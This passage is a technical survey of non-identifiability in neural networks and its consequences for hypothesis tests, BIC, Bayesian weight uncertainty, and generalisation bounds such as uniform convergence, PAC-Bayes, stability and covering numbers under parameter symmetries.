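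One alternative is the split likelihood-ratio test of Wasserman and colleagues (2020), which *A tensor factorization model of multilayer network interdependence* (2022) applies to another non-identifiable model. An analyst divides the data in two, fits the larger model on one part and the smaller model on the other, and compares their likelihoods on the second part. A 5% test rejects the smaller model if the larger model's likelihood is more than 20 times as high. Because the larger model is fitted without the second part, it can't overfit the noise there, so the false-positive rate is at most 5%. The test loses some statistical power because each model is fitted to only part of the data. It also requires the best possible fit of the smaller model, which may be hard to find when the likelihood is not concave. This problem doesn't arise in the tanh example, where the smaller model has no parameters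 to fit.

### Model selection and BIC

A redundant neuron can fit noise, and this also affects predictions. Hagiwara (2002), in *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression*, compared least-squares networks with regular models in a simple setting where the network is larger than the target requires. The networks overfitted more, with a lower expected training error and a higher expected error on new data. *Upper bound of the expected training error of neural network regression* (Hagiwara, Hayasaka and colleagues, 2001) explains why this matters for choosing a network's size. The network information criterion, a general method for choosing the size, relies on a classical expansion that is invalid when the network family contains the target function.

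The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a similar flaw. It scores a model with d parameters by its maximum log-likelihood minus (d/2) log n, which approximates the log of the evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the prior distribution of the parameters. The penalty assumes a unique, non-degenerate optimum. Near such an optimum, the likelihood is high only within a distance of about 1/√n in each of d directions, so the high-likelihood region has a volume proportional to n^(−d/2). The log of this volume gives the penalty.

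In f(x) = abx with true slope 1, the likelihood is high in a strip along the hyperbola ab = 1. As the number of examples n grows, the width of the strip shrinks like 1/√n but its length does not shrink, so the correct penalty is (1/2) log n. BIC uses (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters, which gives log n for this model. With 10,000 examples, the correct penalty is 4.6 and the BIC penalty is 9.2. BIC therefore undervalues models with redundant parameters. The general correction replaces (d/2) log n with λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient.

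Rynkiewicz (2010) proves that BIC still selects the smallest sufficient number of hidden neurons with probability approaching 1 as the sample size n grows, provided the weights are bounded and some further restrictions hold. The penalty eventually outweighs the bounded gain in log-likelihood from extra neurons, but not the loss from having too few, which grows in proportion to n. The proof works for any penalty that grows without limit and more slowly than n, so it does not support the particular factor d/2. It also breaks down for unbounded weights, because the gain from redundant neurons can then grow like log n, as the penalty does.

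### Bayesian uncertainty about the weights

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the Bayesian counterpart of the classical theorem. Under it, the posterior narrows to a Gaussian of width about 1/√n around the true parameters. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) lists three conditions for the theorem: the model family must contain the true distribution, the number of parameters must be finite and fixed, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite. Overparametrised networks violate the third condition.

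Rügamer derives the posterior in the limit of unlimited data for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior on the weights. If the network has exactly as many neurons as the true function needs, this posterior gives equal probability to every ordering of the neurons. The posterior for any one neuron's weights is therefore spread across the weights of all the true neurons, even though every ordering computes the same function.

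Spare neurons add continuous uncertainty. Several neurons can together produce the output of one true neuron, with shares that add up to 1. A neuron with share c has incoming and outgoing weights √c times the true ones, so it contributes c times the true neuron's output. The sum of the squared weights is the same for every division, so a Gaussian prior gives every division the same density. With five inputs and two neurons sharing the output, Rügamer's formula gives each neuron an average share of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, however much data there is.

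Rügamer tested this by fitting networks with 5 to 40 hidden neurons to between 64 and 16,384 examples generated by a network with five hidden neurons. In the fitted networks with five hidden neurons, the variance of the predictions vanished as the number of examples grew, while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. In the wider networks, the shares followed the predicted distribution.

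The calculation probably understates the uncertainty, because it considers only one rescaling of each neuron, the one with the smallest weights. A Gaussian prior of fixed strength makes such settings more likely but doesn't rule out the others. In f(x) = abx, the prior favours (a, b) = (1, 1) over (2, ½), but both keep a positive probability density even with unlimited data.

Someone who only needs predictions can ignore non-identifiability, but it can affect methods that work directly on the weights. In continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, a method may estimate which weights matter for the old task and restrict changes to them. Rügamer found that non-identifiability distorted these estimates and made the restrictions too tight, and that correcting for it helped the network adapt.

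Parts of a non-identifiable network can still be identifiable. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* points out that if a method treats only the output layer as uncertain, its posterior may still narrow with more data. When the hidden neurons are fixed, the output layer is a linear regression on their outputs, so its weights are identifiable unless some of those outputs are linear combinations of others.

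### An error bound that allows a non-convex minimiser set

Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2020), in *Learning, compression, and leakage*, give a guarantee for classifiers that does not require a unique best parameter. Their method takes a region Θ of parameter space around the trained setting. For a new input x, it finds the highest probability that any setting in Θ gives to each class, and chooses the class for which this number is largest. The method's error probability at x exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most

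exp(Δ + L) − 1, where L = log Σ_y max_{θ∈Θ} p_θ(y|x).

Here Δ measures how far the best setting in the region is from the true class probabilities, and is zero if the region contains the true setting. L is the maximal leakage, a quantity from privacy research that in this bound measures how much the predictions for x differ between settings in the region.

For example, suppose there are two classes, and the settings in the region give the first class a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. The highest probabilities are 0.7 for the first class and 0.4 for the second, which sum to 1.1. If Δ is zero, the excess error is at most 0.1. If some settings in the region give the first class probability 1 and others give it probability 0, the sum is 2 and the bound is 1, which is useless. A larger region makes Δ smaller but L larger.

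For convex regions, the paper proves a lemma that bounds L using the distances between the settings that maximise the different class probabilities, multiplied by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix for the input x. The proof bounds the differences in probability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It then expresses this divergence using the Fisher matrix at an intermediate point on the straight line between two settings, which lies in the region because the region is convex. The matrix doesn't need to be invertible, because the bound uses only its largest eigenvalue.

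If there is a unique true setting θ₀ and a consistent estimator, the region can be a ball around the estimate. With enough data the ball contains θ₀, so Δ is zero, and making the ball small makes L small. If the Fisher matrix is also positive definite, the ball and the bound on the excess error can both shrink like 1/√n. The constant in this rate has the matrix's smallest eigenvalue in its denominator, so this rate no longer follows when the matrix is singular.

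For non-identifiable models, Rosas and colleagues replace θ₀ with the set of all parameter settings whose predictions are within ε of the true probabilities. This set may be curved or in several pieces. They assume that the estimator converges to the set, meaning that with enough data, a small ball around the estimate almost always contains a point of the set. One such point is enough to make Δ less than ε.

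The proof applies the lemma to the ball, not to the minimiser set. The ball is convex, although the text of the proof mentions only that it is bounded. The minimiser set does not need to be convex, because the argument requires only that some minimiser lie in the ball. For example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (2, ½) contains a curved piece of the hyperbola ab = 1, along with many points that are not optimal.

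The result has three important limits:

- It gives no rate of convergence for non-identifiable models, and the amount of data required may vary with the input and with where the estimate lies. If abx is the score of a two-class classifier, the largest eigenvalue is proportional to a² + b², which has no upper limit along the hyperbola. The further out the estimate lies, the smaller the ball must be, so a uniform guarantee would need some bound on the weights.
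- It covers a decision rule that searches a region of parameter space for every new input. The paper explains that its proof does not directly extend to ordinary prediction with the trained parameters.
- It assumes that the estimate approaches settings with nearly correct predictions on the whole distribution. Training only guarantees a low loss on the sample, so the theorem assumes most of what a theory of generalisation would need to explain.

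### When non-identifiability helps

A redundant neuron is free to fit noise, and the same freedom allows it to detect weak patterns that a regular model would miss. This explains the two theorems of Chatterjee and Sudijono.

The first theorem, that the best-fitting network beats a constant prediction whenever the average of y depends on x, covers networks of any depth. For sigmoid-like activations it assumes that the inputs have a probability density, and for ReLU it requires at least two neurons in the last hidden layer. The proof has three steps:

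1. If the average of y depends on x, there is a half-space A, the set of inputs on one side of some hyperplane, such that y is correlated with being in A.
2. A network can approximate any function that takes one constant value on A and another outside it, using one very steep sigmoid-like neuron or the difference of two ReLU neurons.
3. The best such step function reduces the mean squared error from Var(y) to Var(y) − Cov(y, 1_A)²/Var(1_A), where 1_A is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere.

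For example, if x is a standard Gaussian variable and y = x² − 1, a step at x = 1.5 reduces the mean squared error from 2 to about 1.4.

The second theorem is a partial converse: for a smooth identifiable model, there is some dataset that contains a real relationship but for which the model's best fit is a constant. The information matrix needs to be invertible, and strong identifiability (close functions must have close parameters) needs to hold, only at one parameter setting θ₀, where the model must compute a constant function.

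Chatterjee and Sudijono construct the dataset by choosing a mean-zero function h that is uncorrelated with the model's derivatives at θ₀, then setting y equal to the constant plus a small multiple of h. Small changes to the parameters then give no first-order improvement. If the multiple is small enough, second-order effects are too weak to help, because the matrix is invertible and any move away from θ₀ therefore also adds a first-order error. Strong identifiability rules out distant settings that might otherwise fit better.

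The logistic curve σ(α + βx), with σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), is constant at ½ when α = β = 0, and its derivatives with respect to α and β there are ¼ and x/4. If x is Gaussian, a bounded even function g with mean zero is uncorrelated with both derivatives. So when the probability that y = 1 is ½ + εg(x) and ε is small, the best logistic fit is still the constant ½.

In the one-neuron network γ + δσ(α + βx), α and β have no effect on the output when δ = 0, so they can take any values. Moving δ away from 0 can therefore add a small multiple of any logistic curve to the constant function, and at least one of these curves correlates with g. Choosing the best curve involves the same kind of maximization over unidentified parameters that inflates the likelihood-ratio statistic in the tanh example.

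The converse does not show that non-identifiability is enough for a model to always learn something, as f(x) = abx illustrates. It constructs one unfavourable dataset for each model, with a weak signal that the model cannot detect, and does not show that identifiable models do badly on typical data. It also does not cover finite samples or training, where the extra freedom has the drawbacks that Fukumizu and Hagiwara describe. Its conditions apply only at a setting that computes a constant function. A smooth model that always learns something must therefore lose identifiability at its constant functions, but this does not determine how many settings compute the function that a trained network ends up with.

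## Generalisation arguments without a unique minimiser

A model can predict well even if nobody can recover its true parameters, so a theory of generalisation only has to link low training loss to low population loss. Learning theorists have four standard ways to do this: bounding the gap between the two losses for every function in the model at once, appealing to the flatness of the loss around the solution, showing that no single training example matters much, and using the curvature of the loss to show that errors shrink quickly. Each argument works for a model with one best parameter setting but has a step that can fail for a model with many.

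### Uniform convergence

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call a training sample ε-representative if training loss and population loss differ by at most ε for every function in a class. A class has uniform convergence if large enough samples are almost always representative, whatever the data distribution. On a representative sample, any function with low training loss also has low population loss, so it does not matter which of several functions with the same low training loss the learner picks. For two-class problems, a class has uniform convergence exactly when it has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way.

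Sample-level multiplicity causes trouble for generalisation arguments. For example, if f(x) = abx + cx² fits the single example x = 1, y = 1 exactly, it predicts 2 + 2c at x = 2, which can be any number. A guarantee for all exact fits has to cover the worst of them, so it is useless even if training always finds f(x) = x. Function-level multiplicity at most inflates estimates of the size of the function class. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) corrects this by using symmetries to reduce covering numbers.

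Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained the same networks in the same way. A small Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy with either set of labels. Without regularisation, its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference, since the networks generalised fairly well without it and often still fitted random labels with it.

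The experiment closely matches the definition of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can fit random labels on the training inputs. The Rademacher complexity of these networks is close to its maximum of 1. A guarantee that depends only on the class must also hold for the network that memorised random labels, so it can't ensure accuracy much better than guessing.

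One fix is to restrict the class to the functions that training finds on real data, usually by limiting some norm of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, using one example per update, until the networks classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). But the weights moved further from their starting point, and the norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so more data gave a worse guarantee. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

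Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which no choice of class helps. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number D of noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part is Gaussian with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, after which its weights are 2mu on the signal and the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, on the rest. If D is much larger than m, its outputs are as follows:

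- On a new input, the output is about 4y, because the new noise is almost uncorrelated with the weights.
- On a training input, it is about 36y, because the input's noise matches its own copy in the weights and adds 32y.
- On a training input with the noise part reversed, it is about −28y, which is the wrong class.

Uniform convergence requires every function in the class to have similar training and population losses on nearly all samples. Because the noise is symmetric, a sample and its reversal are equally likely, and Nagarajan and Kolter prove that any collection of nearly all samples contains some sample together with its reversal. The classifier trained on that sample has almost no population error but gets every reversed example wrong. The best possible uniform convergence bound is therefore close to 1, even if the class contains only functions that the algorithm outputs and all of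 them predict well.

A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons showed the same effect in an experiment with data on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that trained networks have simple decision boundaries overall, with tiny irregularities around the training points. Their result covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, and it doesn't rule out that such bounds could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

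Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. If the class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of the population loss that uses only the training set and the learned function is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and data distribution. Using knowledge of the algorithm helps only partly, because if an algorithm learns certain rich sets of problems well, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution. So a tight bound has to assume something about the data.

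Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor that stays close to the trained one but belongs to a class where uniform convergence works. Their main example is linear regression with more weights than examples, where the trained predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the same labels without the noise. It cannot be computed in practice, but it can be used in a proof. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's generalisation gap, and a separate calculation gives the extra loss from fitting the noise.

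Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead consider only weight vectors that fit the current sample exactly and have length at most B. This avoids the problem of reversed samples, because a function that fails on a sample is not in the class for that sample. For linear regression with n examples and Gaussian inputs, they prove that the expected squared error of all these vectors is at most about

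B² · E‖x‖² / n.

If the noise has variance σ² and the inputs vary in many more than n directions, there is an exact fit of length about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/E‖x‖²), where w* is the true weight vector. Substituting this length for B gives (σ + ‖w*‖√(E‖x‖²/n))². As the second term goes to zero, the bound approaches σ², the error of the best possible predictor. The shortest exact fit therefore predicts well, and so does every exact fit of nearly the same length. Similarly, in f(x) = abx + cx², keeping c between −0.1 and 0.1 keeps the predictions at x = 2 between 1.8 and 2.2.

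The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of functions to generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual functions, such as a low norm, without a theorem that links it to generalisation. Koehler and colleagues provide such a link for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The objection still applies to deep networks, because a low norm helps only if real data have good low-norm fits and training finds them. *Deep lifts* (2026) instead bounds the error of a typical exact fit, rather than the worst one, for networks drawn at random from those that fit the data.

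### Flatness and PAC-Bayes bounds

In the flatness argument, the population loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. At a flat minimum, a small shift raises the loss only a little, so the solution should also do well on new data. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is smaller at flatter minima.

For the model f(x) = abx, the trace of the loss's Hessian at a minimiser is a² + b², so the same function has a trace of 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh and colleagues (2017) showed that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can also change the curvature of the loss without changing the function.

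The argument fails because the size of the shift in parameter space differs between minima. Suppose the true slope is 1.1 and training found a slope of 1. The nearest setting with slope 1.1 is about 0.07 away from (1, 1) but only 0.01 away from (10, 0.1). The minimum at (10, 0.1) is 50 times as sharp but 7 times as close to a correct setting. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so the two effects cancel and the excess loss is 0.005 at both minima.

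One repair is to measure distance by how much the function changes. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) does this for networks with one hidden layer, using changes in the outputs on the training inputs. It treats all settings related by reordering or rescaling as a single point, and it excludes networks with inactive or duplicate neurons. In f(x) = abx, a step of length s across the hyperbola changes the slope by s√(a² + b²), so dividing the trace by a² + b² gives a curvature of 1 at every minimiser.

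However, making a flatness measure fully independent of the parametrisation can stop it from distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. With squared loss and an exact fit, the Hessian is the same matrix that measures changes in the training outputs. Curvature measured relative to those changes is therefore 1 in every direction that affects the training outputs, whichever exact fit is chosen. A useful measure of flatness must also use information from outside the training outputs.

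PAC-Bayes bounds turn the intuition about flatness into a theorem. They apply to a randomised predictor, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Q can depend on the data, but the bound compares it with a prior P that the analyst must fix in advance. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

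average population loss ≤ average training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike uniform convergence, the bound does not charge for the whole class. The usual choice for Q is the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. More noise brings Q closer to a broad prior, which lowers the KL term, and a flat minimum can tolerate more noise before the training loss rises.

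Because the noise is added to the weights, the bound has the same problem as flatness. The table below compares two settings of a and b in f(x) = abx, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each weight and a standard Gaussian prior.

| Quantity | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Excess loss if the true slope is 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Average excess loss after adding noise | 0.01 | 0.50 |
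| KL divergence from the prior | 4.6 | 53.6 |
| KL divergence after the best rescaling | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Both terms of the bound are much worse at (10, 0.1). Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* that the KL term can grow without limit in this way even for a single ReLU neuron. They prove that the PAC-Bayes theorem remains valid if we replace the weights with quantities that rescaling doesn't change: the products of weights along each path through the network, and the signs of the weights. The new KL term is never larger than the original, but it is hard to compute because a product of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian and different paths share weights.

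As a practical alternative, Rouchouse and colleagues search for the rescaling that minimises the KL term. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, this rescaling is unique, and an algorithm that adjusts one neuron at a time converges to it. On MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million, the KL term typically fell by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, which made some vacuous bounds informative.

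In the last row of the table, rescaling the whole distribution, including its noise, cuts the KL term at (10, 0.1) from 53.6 to 5.0. The randomised predictor stays the same, so its average excess loss is still 0.50. The bound no longer depends on which parameters represent a given distribution over functions, but adding equal noise to every weight still gives different distributions over functions at the two settings.

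Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that PAC-Bayes bounds and similar tools already explain why very large models generalise. In Wilson's view, a model can be highly flexible and still generalise if it has a soft preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. The bounds allow for this, but they are small only when training ends in a region to which the prior gives enough weight, and they do not explain why this happens for real data and ordinary training. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, as usually derived, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

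### Stability

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the loss of the resulting model on any input. If the change is at most β, the expected gap between population and training loss is also at most β. This bound holds for a model class of any size.

The classical proof of stability assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Suppose no single example has a gradient longer than G. Replacing one of n examples then changes the gradient of the average loss by at most 2G/n. Because the curvature is at least μ, the minimiser moves by at most 2G/(μn), and the loss on any example changes by at most 2G²/(μn). If the loss is flat along some direction, μ is zero and the proof gives no limit on how far the minimiser moves.

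Suppose that replacing one training example changes the best slope of f(x) = abx from 1 to 1.01. One training run could end at (a, b) = (1, 1) and another at (10, 0.101). The weights are about 9 apart, but the functions differ only by 0.01x. In this small model, such a large gap requires different starting points, and stability proofs usually exclude that case by giving both runs the same starting point and random choices. The weights of large networks can end up far apart even then. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same starting point on two independent samples and found that the distance between the final weights grew with the number of examples, even though the test error fell.

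The natural fix is to compare predictions instead of parameters. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) tracks the difference Δ_t between the predictions of two runs whose training sets differ in one example. If Δ_{t+1} ≤ aΔ_t + b at every step, with a < 1, the difference never exceeds b/(1 − a). For example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.001 give a limit of 0.01. In the general version, a and b can change from step to step.

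Katende also sketches a proof that this kind of stability can't explain every case. In some linear regression problems, the shortest exact fit has almost the lowest possible population loss, but replacing one example changes some of its predictions by a large amount. The stability argument fails here because it considers the worst input, while the large changes are in directions that contribute little to the population loss. Two functions that both have nearly the lowest possible squared loss must be close to each other on average over inputs.

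Requiring stability on every dataset is too strict. Zhang and colleagues point out that uniform stability depends on the algorithm and not on the labels. The same algorithm has a 90-point gap between training and test accuracy when trained on random labels, so any version of stability that explains its success on true labels has to take the data into account.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, measure stability directly. They split the training set into five parts and train five extra networks, each on four of the parts. Their bound on the error of the original network adds three error rates, each with an allowance for sampling error:

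- how often a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the extra network's last hidden layer, is wrong on the part that the extra network did not see;
- how often this classifier disagrees with the extra network;
- how often the extra network disagrees with the original network on new unlabelled inputs.

The third rate measures stability, and reordering or rescaling neurons has no effect on it. The error bound for a ResNet-50 image classifier is 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 8.0 percentage points above the actual test error. Bazinet and colleagues use a similar idea without retraining the original network. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good error bound of its own, then add to that bound the rate at which the two models disagree on unlabelled data.

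These bounds are among the tightest for unmodified networks, partly because they rely on held-out data. Gastpar and colleagues describe a validation set as a measurement after the fact that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises, and this is partly true of these bounds too. Göring and colleagues could bound an extra network's error directly from its mistakes on the data it did not see. Using the nearest-neighbour classifier loosens the bound but helps with diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues destroyed the clustering of classes in the hidden layer, the network still fitted its training data perfectly but no longer generalised.

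Another approach keeps the analysis in parameter space but restricts where training can end. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, study sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat minima by computing each gradient at a nearby point with higher loss. They consider wide networks with one hidden layer and assume that a nearly exact fit exists within distance g of the starting point. After T steps on n training examples, the expected gap between population and training loss is at most of order g²/n + 1/T. If the data are separable in a suitable sense and T is proportional to n, the bound is close to 1/n.

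Flatness plays almost no part in this result. The theorem limits the distance to the nearby point to 1/(ηT²), where η is the step size and T is the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this distance is 10⁻⁷, so the algorithm is almost the same as ordinary gradient descent. The generalisation bound is small because the weights stay close to where they started, so the result does not cover distant minimisers.

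### Curvature and fast rates

Strong convexity also guarantees that gradient descent reaches a minimum quickly. This can't hold near a curved set of minimisers, but the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality is enough for the same conclusion. It requires that

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*)

for some positive μ, where L* is the lowest possible loss. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, and it must be steep wherever the loss is high. The inequality does not restrict the shape of the minimiser set. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, a gradient step of size 1/β multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/β.

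For f(x) = abx, the excess loss is ½(ab − 1)² and its gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a). Therefore

½‖∇L‖² = ½(ab − 1)²(a² + b²) = (a² + b²) × excess loss.

The inequality holds in any region where a² + b² is at least μ. It fails only in regions that include (0, 0) or come arbitrarily close to it, because the gradient is zero there but the excess loss is ½. If training starts at (1.5, 1), the product ab falls from 1.5 to 1. Since a² + b² is at least 2ab, μ = 2 works along the whole path. The inequality also limits how far the weights travel. For very small steps, the path length is at most √(2 × initial excess loss/μ), which is about 0.35 here. The distance from the starting point to the final setting is about 0.30.

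Liu and colleagues apply a version of this condition to large networks. For squared loss, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs on the training inputs. μ is positive when the rank of J equals n, the number of training examples, which requires at least n parameters. They show that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the condition around their starting point, so gradient descent finds an exact fit nearby.

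The condition explains why training succeeds but not why the trained model generalises. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels almost as easily as true ones. Any claim about new data must combine the condition with an argument about which fits lie near the starting point.

The convexity of the set of functions also affects how quickly the population loss approaches the best possible value as the sample size n grows. A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. *The Importance of Convexity in Learning with Squared Loss* (Lee, Bartlett and Williamson, 1998) showed that for a convex class of limited complexity, the excess loss can shrink at a rate of about 1/n. For a non-convex class, a learner that must output a member of the class can't do better than 1/√n on some targets.

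The hard targets lie midway between two functions in the class. Suppose the class contains only the constants 1 and −1, and y has variance 1 and a mean very close to zero. The loss of −1 minus the loss of 1 is 2y on each example, so its sample average has a standard error of 2/√n. If the mean of y is 1/√n, the constant 1 has an expected loss lower by 2/√n, but −1 has the lower average loss on the sample about 16% of the time. The expected excess loss is then about 0.32/√n, or 0.0032 for 10,000 examples. If the class contained every constant between −1 and 1, the learner could choose the sample average, and the excess loss would be about 1/(2n), or 0.00005.

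Convex classes have a fast rate because any function with nearly the lowest loss must be close to the single best function. The two functions then have similar losses on most examples, so comparing them involves little noise. The comparison between two distant functions stays noisy even when their population losses are equal.

The minimisers of f(x) = abx form a curve, but the model's excess loss still shrinks like 1/n because its functions are all the straight lines through the origin, which form a convex class. The functions of a small network generally don't form a convex class, because the average of two networks usually needs more neurons than either. For example, a single ReLU neuron without a bias can compute max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but not their average, |x|/2. If the target is |x| and the inputs are symmetric around zero, max(0, x) and max(0, −x) are equally good best fits. No symmetry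 of the network relates them, and a slight change to the target can make one better than the other.

The fast rate can be recovered by letting the learner average functions from the class, by using a network wide enough to contain such averages, or by assuming that the target has a unique best fit. Rynkiewicz makes the last assumption to show that, for networks with redundant neurons, the squared difference from the true function shrinks like 1/n.

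### Functions or a choice of minimiser

Rescaling-invariant bounds and measures of disagreement describe functions instead of parameters. The other repairs above specify which minimiser training reaches, using limits on the norm of the weights or on their distance from the starting point.

When different parameter settings give the same function, as in f(x) = abx, a theory only needs to describe the function. When different functions fit the training data equally well, as in f(x) = abx + cx² with a single training example, a theory of good generalisation must also explain why training is likely to produce a function that predicts well on new data.

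## The view that most of the multiplicity is relabelling

Two networks that differ only in the order and scale of their hidden neurons compute the same function. On one view, most of the surplus solutions of neural networks are duplicates of this kind. Zhao and colleagues hold that symmetry accounts for much of the redundancy in over-parameterised models. Dong and Cheng argue that theorists should attribute complexity to classes of equivalent parameter settings rather than to individual settings. The aim is to group all parameter settings that compute the same function and then theorise about the groups.

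On this view, a network can represent far fewer distinct functions than it has parameter settings, so generalisation bounds that count settings are too pessimistic. This is true, but correcting for it tightens the bounds only slightly for all but the narrowest networks. The view also holds that separate training runs find nearly the same solution with its neurons in a different order. Experiments support the weaker claim that trained networks can often be averaged after their neurons are aligned.

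### One point for each group

Mathematicians call the space of groups a quotient. For f(x) = abx, each nonzero slope s corresponds to one group, the hyperbola ab = s, so the quotient replaces the plane of settings (a, b) with a line of slopes. On that line the excess loss is ½(s − 1)², which is convex and has a single minimum. Slope 0 is an exception because rescaling does not relate all the settings with ab = 0.

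Dong and Cheng restrict their quotient to regular settings, where the only small changes that preserve the function are rescalings. How restrictive this is depends on the activation. In a network with quadratic neurons, f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)², the function depends only on the matrix Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. If two neurons have the same outgoing weight, replacing w₁ and w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 leaves Q unchanged, although this is neither a reordering nor a rescaling. With 10 inputs and 100 neurons, such a network has 1,100 parameters, but Q has 55 independent entries. Rescaling accounts for 100 of the 1,045 surplus dimensions, while grouping settings by Q removes all of them.

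Grouping also loses information that matters for training. The settings (1, 0.5) and (0.1, 5) both give f(x) = 0.5x. If the data follow y = x, very small gradient steps change the slope ab at a rate of (a² + b²)(1 − ab), which is initially 0.625 for (1, 0.5) and about 12.5 for (0.1, 5). Both runs still end at slope 1, but they would end at different functions if the model were f(x) = abx + cx², with c starting at 0, and the only training example were x = 1, y = 1. The run from (1, 0.5) would reach about 0.8x + 0.2x², which gives 2.4 at x = 2, while the run from (0.1, 5) would give about 2.04. A theory of training therefore can't work with the groups alone, because members of the same group can learn different functions from the same data.

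### Covering numbers

The counting claim is easiest to test with covering numbers. The covering number of a class of functions is the smallest number of functions from the class needed for every member to be within ε of at least one of them on every input. For example, the class of lines f(x) = sx with slopes between −1 and 1, on inputs between −1 and 1, has a covering number of 100 at ε = 0.01, because each chosen slope covers an interval of length 0.02.

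Covering the parameters of abx instead of the functions ignores the symmetry and overestimates the covering number. To guarantee that ab is within 0.01 of its target, a and b should each be within 0.005 of theirs. This takes 200 values of each, or 40,000 pairs. The covering number depends only on the functions and is 100, so the estimate from parameters is 400 times too high. The estimate grows like ε⁻², while the covering number grows like ε⁻¹.

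Covering numbers lead to guarantees through uniform convergence. For N functions with losses between 0 and 1, and n training examples, the gap between training loss and population loss is, with high probability, at most about √(log N / (2n)) for all N functions at once, so the bound grows only with the square root of log N.

### How far symmetry reduces the count

Deng and colleagues first ask whether ReLU networks have any symmetries besides reordering and positive rescaling. They consider maps from the whole parameter space to itself that preserve every network's function and are quasianalytic, a smoothness condition under which a map's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. They prove that every such map is a fixed reordering combined with a positive rescaling.

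The proof starts from regions where no neuron switches on or off, so the output is a polynomial whose terms are products of weights along paths through the network. Only finitely many such polynomials exist, and a function-preserving map can only shuffle them, so applying the map enough times returns every polynomial to itself. Deng and colleagues show that the repeated map must keep each path product fixed, and that only rescalings do this. They then compare where the original and transformed networks have kinks, which identifies the reordering.

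The theorem leaves room for redundancy at particular settings, such as those with dead neurons.

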